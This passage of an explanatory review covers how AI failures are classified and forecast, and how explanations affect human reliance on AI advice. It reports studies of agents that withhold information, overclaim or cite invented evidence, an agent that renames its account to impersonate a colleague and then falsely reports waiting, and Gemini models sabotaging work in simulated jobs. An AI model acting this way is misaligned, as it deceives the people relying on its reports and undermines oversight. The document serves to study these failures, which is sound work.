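Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

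Suppose two people label 100 of the lender's errors as "empty field" or "other" and agree on 80. If each uses "empty field" half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.50 and κ is 0.60. If each uses it for 80 of the 100 errors, *p*ₑ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and κ is about 0.38. A high κ means that people apply the categories consistently, but they could still be wrong about what caused the errors.

### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

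The best-known taxonomy of this kind covers systems in which several agents work together on a task, for example one writing a program and another testing it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They read 150 traces closely and identified 14 failure modes, which they sorted into three groups.

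| Group | Failure modes | Share of labelled failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning | 36.9% |
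| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all; checking it incorrectly | 21.3% |

After three rounds of labelling and revision, the annotators reached a κ of 0.88.

In one labelled trace, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in to an account with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the documentation that login requires a phone number, but doesn't tell the supervisor. It tries the email address, the login fails, and the task fails after several more exchanges. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information. They also note that the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, which is another of the 14 failure modes, so a single breakdown can fit two categories.

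The label helps an engineer choose what kind of repair to consider, such as making agents report what they learn from documentation. It doesn't explain why the phone agent didn't share the information. Finding out why would require an output explanation for the message in which the agent went ahead with the email address.

### How well annotators agree

Later studies report quite different levels of agreement.

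| Study | What annotators labelled | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cemri and colleagues | 14 failure modes | 0.88 after three rounds |
| Fei and colleagues | 45 failure patterns | 0.85 after five rounds |
| Luan and colleagues | Main category, out of four | 0.62 |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | 65 failure types | 0.3–0.4 in a pilot, later 0.65 and 0.72 |

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, merged the most common modes from the multi-agent taxonomy into four categories. Three annotators then labelled 536 failed runs, most of them from tasks on websites. Their agreement on the main category was only κ = 0.62, even with four categories instead of 14. A fourth person reviewed every run, and in 21% of them the final set of categories differed from everything the three annotators had proposed.

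The difference probably has a lot to do with when the researchers measured agreement. The 0.88 came at the end of several rounds in which the annotators discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. The three annotators in Luan and colleagues' study practised on examples and then labelled the whole collection independently. They also had to pick one main category for runs where several things went wrong. An organization that trained its own staff to use a published taxonomy should therefore expect something closer to 0.62.

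*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) shows how much the definitions matter. The study uses 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. In the pilot, agreement between annotators (κ) was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because people interpreted borderline cases differently. The researchers then added rules for these cases, such as counting the choice of a wrong tool in a plan as a planning failure, and a call to the right tool with badly formed input as an execution failure. A second annotator who hadn't seen the earlier labels then classified samples by type of failure, reaching a κ of 0.65 for the GitHub sample and 0.72 for the sample from papers.

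Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, for a total of 800 runs. They found that annotators could judge a failure more easily when it left an artefact, such as a program that contradicts the written report. Labels were less reliable when annotators had to judge the agent's reasoning, and the researchers have less confidence in all their rates for those failures. They report no separate agreement score (κ) for that group.

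This uncertainty affects the main finding, because the most common of the 45 patterns belongs to the less reliable group. In this pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one chemistry task, the agent noted in its review that a control calculation gave exactly zero only because of how the agent had set it up, but it still presented the contrast with that control as its main result.

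A language model labelled all 800 runs, and its instructions may have raised the rates. An automatic check normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems, or with fewer than three in the agent's review of its own work. After a rejection, the model had to find at least five more problems on its next attempt. A model that has to find three faults in every self-review will find some that a reader without that requirement would overlook.

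A model that could open the agent's files and rerun calculations agreed fairly well with human labels on the 50 runs that people had also labelled (κ = 0.75). A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass and without the detailed instructions, reached 0.53 and missed more of the failures. Some failures can't be seen in the transcript, such as when the agent reports an experiment that its program never ran.

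### Whether the categories predict anything

A failure category is more useful to an overseer if it distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the multi-agent taxonomy to agents based on three newer models. The largest difference between failed and successful runs was in incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong output. This occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. If half of all runs failed, a run with this label would have an 83% chance of being a failure for Gemini 3 Flash and a 65% chance for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison is partly circular, though, because an agent can approve a wrong output only when one exists.

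*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for debates, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The study labeled errors automatically, without using the final outcome. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But the group persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Counting these two errors would therefore predict failure much better than counting every error.

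Pitre and colleagues also used their categories to build early-warning models, which predict whether an error will begin in the next round. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on 304 debates. It used only the pattern of the agents' answers, such as how much they disagreed, how often they changed their minds and how confident they were, and not the text of their messages.

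| Error | Warnings that were right | Errors predicted in advance | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing too early | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Not recovering after a disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Not recovering after an "unknown" answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

These figures imply that the model for agreeing too early gave about 150 warnings, about 60 of them false alarms, and missed about 40 of the 134 affected debates. In their introduction, Pitre and colleagues call the share of errors predicted in advance "very high", which is hard to reconcile with 69–74%. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed predicted 97% of the cases of early agreement, but fewer than half its warnings were right. The model for "unknown" answers looks good enough to be useful, but the one for disagreements is hardly better than never warning.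 Pitre and colleagues suggest responses to each warning, such as checking the evidence before the group settles on an answer, but they didn't test whether these would keep a debate from failing.

Classifying failures can also help researchers fix them. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures on 150 programming problems into 25 subcategories. It compares three tools built on the same language model. The tool with a fixed sequence of stages tended to fail early, by looking for the bug in the wrong place, while the more flexible agents often got stuck in loops during the repair. The researchers therefore added a second agent to review the first one's strategy. The pair solved 24 of 108 problems that the original agent had failed to solve, although that agent might have solved a few of them on a second attempt.

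### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

All these methods require failures to study, but some failures are too rare to appear in a test. As the 3/*n* bound shows, a model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail thousands of times in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same tests by measuring how close the model came to failing each one.

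If a language model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

Jones and colleagues next estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. They found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law in *n*, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate it to larger *n*.

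Suppose *Q* is 0.1% for 100 queries and 1% for 1,000. Then −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.07 at 10,000 queries and 2.05 at 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 4.6% and 13%. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 queries could then expect 100,000 user queries to include at least one that elicits a harmful answer about one time in eight.

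Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including some with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average forecast was off by a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries, instead of the ten with the highest probabilities, did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the original method.

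The results were better in a smaller, more realistic test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well for predicting whether some system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would make the model choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question.

A factor of ten may be accurate enough to decide whether a model needs more work before release. But the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens under distribution shift, and they point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model. The method also can't discover unknown failure modes, because someone has to specify the behaviour beforehand.

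### Finding weak slices automatically

In the lender's case, the auditors found the 40% error rate because they thought of splitting the decisions by type of employment. *Slice discovery* algorithms search for groups with high error rates without a person choosing the property that defines them. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced *Domino*, which does this for images.

1. A network trained on pictures and their captions turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
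2. The algorithm groups the images by these lists, their correct labels and the model's predictions, all at once. Images in a group therefore tend to look alike and to have the same kind of error.
3. It searches for a phrase whose own list of numbers is close to the group's, and offers this as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 slices that they knew about in advance. It correctly identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

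A person also has to work out what the images in a group, or slice, have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two algorithms and asked them to suggest where an object-recognition model did badly. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but participants had trouble forming the right hypotheses. One likely reason is that the images in a slice usually share several properties. If most of them show bicycles at night and most are blurred, the model might have trouble with bicycles, darkness, blur or some combination.

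The high error rate of a discovered slice is also weak evidence by itself, because the algorithm selected the slice for its errors. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and its errors follow no pattern. Among 1,000 random groups of 20 images, about 16 would still have an error rate of at least 20%. To confirm a slice, someone has to write down its description, collect new images that fit it and measure the error rate again. (The next section covers what happens when users are told about a model's weak slices.)

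### From many explanations to a failure mode

Slice discovery groups inputs by their content and errors. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues instead grouped inputs by the explanations of the model's predictions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

An image classifier recognised horses with high accuracy in a standard collection of photographs. Researchers made an attribution map for each horse picture, shrank the maps to a common size, and grouped similar maps with a clustering algorithm. The clusters showed that the classifier identified horses in several ways. In some pictures it relied on the horse and its rider, and in others on hurdles and similar surroundings. Other maps highlighted a corner with a tag naming the photograph's source. About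 a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag.

They then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified the car as a horse.

An attentive viewer could have spotted the tag in a single map, but couldn't have told whether the model relied on it once or hundreds of times. Clustering gave a rough estimate of how often it did, without the researchers having to read every map. Counting errors on the same collection wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the tag helped the model get those pictures right, and the errors would only come later, on horse pictures without a tag.

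The method worked because the pictures contained the tag and the maps for tagged pictures differed from the rest. As with the hand X-rays, maps of untagged pictures would not have helped. At the Dutch retailer, LIME gave much the same explanations for good and bad forecasts, so clustering those explanations would probably not have separated the errors either.

### Investigating one incident

Incident investigators start with a single failure and try to classify it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

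The waiting is the visible symptom, but the error began when the agent decided to rename an account. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back in this way, recording where the error entered, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and what kind of check could have caught it. Half of the errors entered within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did all the annotation and read each run only once, so these percentages are less certain than they look.

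One finding doesn't depend on the annotation. While reading their first 20 runs, the researchers noticed crashes that coincided with made-up answers. They then wrote a program to search for the same pattern in all 184 runs of one of their collections. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system (45%), the model provider's content filter had stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed most of these failures to a different agent. Explaining a few odd outputs led the researchers to a failure mode that earlier taxonomies had missed.

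*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) uses a similar procedure for programming agents. An annotator starts from the failed test, finds the step that produced the error, and traces back through the earlier decisions that led to it until no earlier step is at fault. Two annotators working independently agreed fairly well on the earliest step at fault (κ = 0.73).

Even a convincing chain is only a hypothesis about the cause. Correcting the suspected step and rerunning the whole task may succeed by luck. When Luan and colleagues reran their 536 failed tasks without correcting anything, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, although they had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. They therefore built a system that replays the recorded run up to the suspected step and lets the agents continue from there. Correcting that step rescued 108 runs (20%), while the best method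 that restarted the whole task rescued 37 (7%) in up to three attempts.

### Explaining misbehaviour in simulated work

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, May 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured and investigated sabotage by Gemini models. It placed the models in 17 simulated jobs, such as programming and research, that gave them an incentive to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. At that rate, someone would need 100 to 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

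To find what caused the misbehaviour, the researchers then had an investigator agent run experiments that changed parts of a scenario. Many cases came from what they call overeagerness, in which the model played its assigned role too fully or pursued its goal too hard. A developer could try to reduce overeagerness by changing how the model treats instructions, but that might do nothing about a model whose goal was to cause harm.

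When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, sabotage usually fell close to zero. The 2% to 3% rate therefore applies to those 17 scenarios and isn't a forecast for ordinary use. A company could get a higher or lower rate for the same model by choosing different scenarios.

### Hidden causes, missing categories and changing rates

A category often describes a symptom that can have several causes. Li, Bahsoon and Chen give the example of an agent whose call to an outside tool fails. The agent may have invented part of the request, the tool may be out of service, or the tool may have returned a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. An engineer would need to change the agent in the first case, wait for or replace the tool in the second, and possibly change both in the third. Cases in which web agents invented page elements also looked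 alike from outside, but no small set of internal components accounted for the failure.

A taxonomy also covers only the kinds of failure its creators have seen. Saturation means that more runs from the same collection add no new kinds, but a different collection might. Li, Bahsoon and Chen found that 63% of their failures from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14 multi-agent modes, partly because their data included single agents and faulty outside services. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It found new failures, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. Three of the original 14 modes couldn't occur because they require the agents to share one conversation.

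The rates also depend on where the reports came from. Failures of outside tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those from research papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1% respectively. Programmers may be more likely to report a crash than a poor plan, so neither set of figures shows how often these failures occur in use.

Rates also change when an organization switches to a new model, though not for every failure. In their study of research agents, Fei and colleagues found overclaiming among the ten most common patterns for all eight systems. But GPT-5 mini cited invented evidence in 61 of 100 runs, and GLM-5.2 in only 13. Qwen3.7-Max reported invented results in 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3. An organization that replaced one of these models could keep using the same 45 definitions but would have to count the failures again.

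## Experiments with human overseers

People often have to decide whether to accept a particular AI recommendation, and even an up-to-date count of the system's failures doesn't settle the question. Researchers study these decisions by showing people the same recommendations with different information about the AI, then comparing how accurately they decide.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right, will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To reduce both, information has to make people agree more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong. An explanation that helps people predict the AI's outputs might not do this.

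### Explanations and confidence scores

Many early studies found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In a study on predicting income, for example, people alone were right 65% of the time, the AI 75%, and people helped by the AI 73%. Explanations could have improved accuracy in such studies just by persuading people to defer to the AI, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

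Bansal and colleagues ran studies with 1,626 users on three tasks, using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

| Task | Questions | People's accuracy in a pilot | AI's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 20 | 67% | 65% |

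Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert. Participants earned more for accurate answers, and on the review tasks they couldn't earn the largest bonuses by copying the AI.

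With only the recommendation and the confidence score, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone in the main study. When explanations of the AI's answer were added, people judged 88% correctly. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy over showing just the recommendation and the confidence score.

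The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. But on the book reviews, people shown explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to be suspicious of it.

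The confidence scores already gave participants some information about where the AI fails. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 where it was less confident (28%) and on 1 of the other 25 (4%). Bansal and colleagues tried to use this pattern by explaining the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to notice the AI's one mistake among its more confident answers, and to work out the right answer whenever they doubted the AI.

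Participants' opinions poorly reflected these results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found its assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

### Faulty explanations

If people use explanations to judge whether to trust an AI, bad explanations should make them trust it less. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 participants, who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most participants saw a model's prediction before guessing, and some also saw a saliency map. The prediction always came from the same fairly accurate model, but the map could come from that model, from another model trained to rely partly on the background, or from a program that highlighted random areas near the edge of the photograph.

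| What participants saw | Average error in years |
| --- | --- |
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the map from the background model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

The model's predictions helped, but none of the maps significantly changed accuracy. Giving the model a name and a face worked as well as the best map. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction, and the faulty maps didn't significantly reduce it, even when the prediction was poor. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for how reasonable and easy to understand they were, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones. One participant noticed that the model had done badly at recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages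 sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

This participant's reasoning had some basis, since the predictions did come from a good model. The experiment also can't rule out a moderate loss of trust, because the random maps could have moved guesses up to about a year and a half further from the predictions. Still, an overseer shouldn't count on people to reject a model when its explanations look wrong.

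Convincing explanations may be more dangerous than poor ones. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people an AI's answers to reading comprehension questions, half of which were wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to performance, but people who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations tended to do better. Participants rated Integrated Gradients worst and performed best with it. This pattern is partly a result of the design, because it makes sense to distrust an AI that is wrong half the time. The paper also describes a meta-analysis that searched hundreds of studies, found only nine with suitable comparisons, and showed no significant benefit from adding explanations to an AI's advice.

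### Newer trials with language models and professionals

These studies mostly tested members of the public with older systems. Language models can write fluent explanations, and professionals may be better at judging them.

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, on skin conditions, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main figures. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

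The net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong, which can differ greatly between slices. Suppose the figures are percentage-point changes from unaided accuracy and apply to the lender's officers. Recommendations with explanations would then raise the officers' accuracy by about 12 points for applicants who aren't self-employed, where the model is right 96.5% of the time. They would lower it slightly for the self-employed, where the model is right 60% of the time (0.6 × 13.4 − 0.4 × 21.1 = −0.4). The lender could see a large average benefit and miss that its officers were doing no better on the group where the model is wrong most often.

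The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with both the prediction and an explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The explanations did make their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

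Trained professionals can also be misled by AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also describes 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone at several diagnostic tasks. The benefits varied widely, and publication bias may have inflated them. The meta-analyses also measured the effect of the models' assistance as a whole, so they don't show that explanations help.

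*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a real selection process, in which 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, screened 48 proposals submitted to a competition for health projects. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, the rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone.

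In an earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. When the criteria were objective, the rationale made no significant difference. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version with a more negative conclusion. Recommendations alone improved decisions compared with unaided screening, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales more often rejected proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In the 2025 version, both kinds of AI help were better than none, so whether recommendations with rationales improve on unaided screening seems to depend on the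 analysis. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result for AI advice that combines several types of data. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. Explanations therefore improved decisions overall, but the study warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

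### Mental models of an AI's errors

People who work with an AI gradually learn when to doubt it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers know this and override it when they see snow. They don't need an explanation of how the camera chose its setting for a particular picture.

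Some failures are easier to learn than others. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues studied how users form mental models of where an AI fails. Cabrera and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that people worked best with systems whose *error boundary*, the line between inputs the AI gets right and wrong, was *parsimonious* (simple to define) and *non-stochastic* (predictable, so the AI fails consistently on the inputs the boundary covers).

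The failure mode of the lender's model, "self-employed", is easy to remember but doesn't predict errors well, because the model gets 60% of those applications right. If officers reversed every decision about self-employed applicants, they would make 240 mistakes instead of the model's 160. They would have to assess each application themselves, which would help only if they were right more than 60% of the time. Knowing that many of the errors come from an empty box on the form would be more useful, because officers could check for it.

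### Telling people where the AI fails

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people benefit from reading about an AI's weaknesses instead of discovering them on their own. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third also saw behaviour descriptions when the input was of a type the AI often got wrong. The descriptions were short statements, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of input.

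Each participant judged 30 inputs. The researchers set the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary inputs, 2 of 5 from one weak slice and 1 of 5 from another. For the fake reviews, the weak slices were short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI was therefore right 73% of the time, although the researchers told participants its overall accuracy was 90%.

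| Task | AI with behaviour descriptions, compared with no AI | Better than both people alone and the AI alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points more accurate | No |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points more accurate | Yes |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. On the satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could do little to help. On the other two tasks, only the group with descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. But that group didn't do significantly better overall than the group that saw the AI's answers without descriptions, which is the comparison that matters most for an organisation already using an AI. With about 25 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

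Cabrera and colleagues identify two mechanisms. The first is that people corrected the AI's mistakes in the slices they had read about. This clearly happened with two similar woodpecker species. People could distinguish them without the AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and recovered when they also read a description of the AI's tendency to confuse the two.

The second mechanism is that people relied more on the AI for inputs without a warning, where it was right 95% of the time. On the fake reviews, the improvement came mainly from these ordinary inputs. This benefit of describing failures was unexpected, but the evidence for it is weaker, because seeing the AI's answers without any descriptions also improved accuracy on ordinary inputs.

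The fake reviews also show that it can be hard to act on a known failure rate. There were only two possible answers, so someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak slices and followed it elsewhere would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews (87%). But participants' accuracy in the weak slices didn't improve, and overall they remained less accurate than the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. Perhaps a description should recommend an action as well as give the failure rate.

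### Onboarding and case-by-case advice

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested both training people and recommending an action to them. Its method looks for groups of inputs where people misjudge the AI, which may not be where the AI makes the most mistakes.

1. They recorded how people performed alone and when people with access to the AI chose to use its answer.
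2. An algorithm searched for groups of similar inputs where people relied on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model described each group in words. It then refined the description using inputs that seemed to fit but lay outside the group, and inputs in the group that seemed not to fit.
4. In an onboarding session, new participants answered an example from each group and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description, saw more examples, and learned whether to use or ignore the AI there.

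During the main task, some participants also, or instead, received advice to rely on the AI or ignore it for particular inputs. One task was to detect traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
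| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With case-by-case advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding significantly improved the detection of traffic lights, and people also took less time per image. Participants in every condition had already read a summary of the AI's accuracy, including on unusual subgroups, so onboarding helped beyond what the summary provided. Practice with examples may have made the difference. A simpler form of onboarding used groups found by Domino and gave examples without descriptions. It reached 80.4%, which wasn't a significant improvement.

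Case-by-case advice didn't significantly help on either task. Accuracy on the exam questions fell by about five points, although this could be chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. People have to decide whether to trust the advice, just as they do with the original recommendation. But on the traffic-light task, the results with advice and with onboarding were too close to show that onboarding works better.

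Mozannar and colleagues suggest that onboarding didn't help with exam questions because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants and its explanations were convincing. The descriptions may also have been too vague. A traffic-light lesson could concern highways at night, which people recognise immediately, but one description for the exam questions referred to "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". This error boundary is far from simple by the standards of the 2019 study, and few people could use it to recognise the next question where the AI might fail.

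Another option, called *selective prediction*, is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that, in cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right diagnosis 53% of the time when they saw its answer and 62% with selective prediction. False positives in these cases fell from 44% to 21%. Overall, selective prediction led to more missed diagnoses, although the rate in these cases rose only from 44% to 46%. Clinicians may have taken the absence of an AI answer as a sign that nothing was wrong with the patient.

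### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps a person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI answers that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Checking the route takes seconds, while finding one may take several minutes. People can therefore accept the correct routes and spend their time on mazes where the AI made a mistake. However, an invalid route doesn't prove that no valid one exists.

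Highlighting the words that influenced a classifier rarely lets people check its answer. If the AI highlights a positive sentence in a beer review, the review may still be negative overall. The AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, so a person who rejects its reasoning must still solve the problem themselves. Fok and Weld listed 29 experiments. In the five where explanations clearly helped people and an AI do better together than either did alone, the explanations let people check the answer. People and the AI also did well together in three others, but people did just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score.

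By this account, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If a route drawn through a maze leads to the exit, it doesn't matter whether the AI used that route to find it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn how an AI behaves over time, or help developers debug it.

Several of the other trials fit this account. A saliency map on a face doesn't let anyone verify the person's age. When the competition's evaluators could check an objective claim against the proposal, the rationales didn't increase compliance. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection also overrode them more often, though they may have clicked because they already had doubts. Verification also requires knowledge, which would explain why physicians resisted wrong explanations of skin conditions better than laypeople did.

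Other results are harder to reconcile with it. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, the answers came directly from a text that participants could read. Some explanations highlighted parts of that text, but these didn't improve performance, perhaps because participants could already check the answers without the highlighting. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with a language model that cited passages from its sources. Some answers and citations were wrong, which the invitations to the study hadn't mentioned. The physicians became more accurate, but they also relied on some of the model's wrong answers. Although the citations made it possible to check the answers, they may also have made the answers look already checked.

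The theory could also be circular. Whether an explanation "allows verification" is a matter of degree, and researchers could easily decide this after seeing whether people did better. A stronger test would be to measure in advance how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each explanation, then use those measurements to predict which explanations will improve their decisions.

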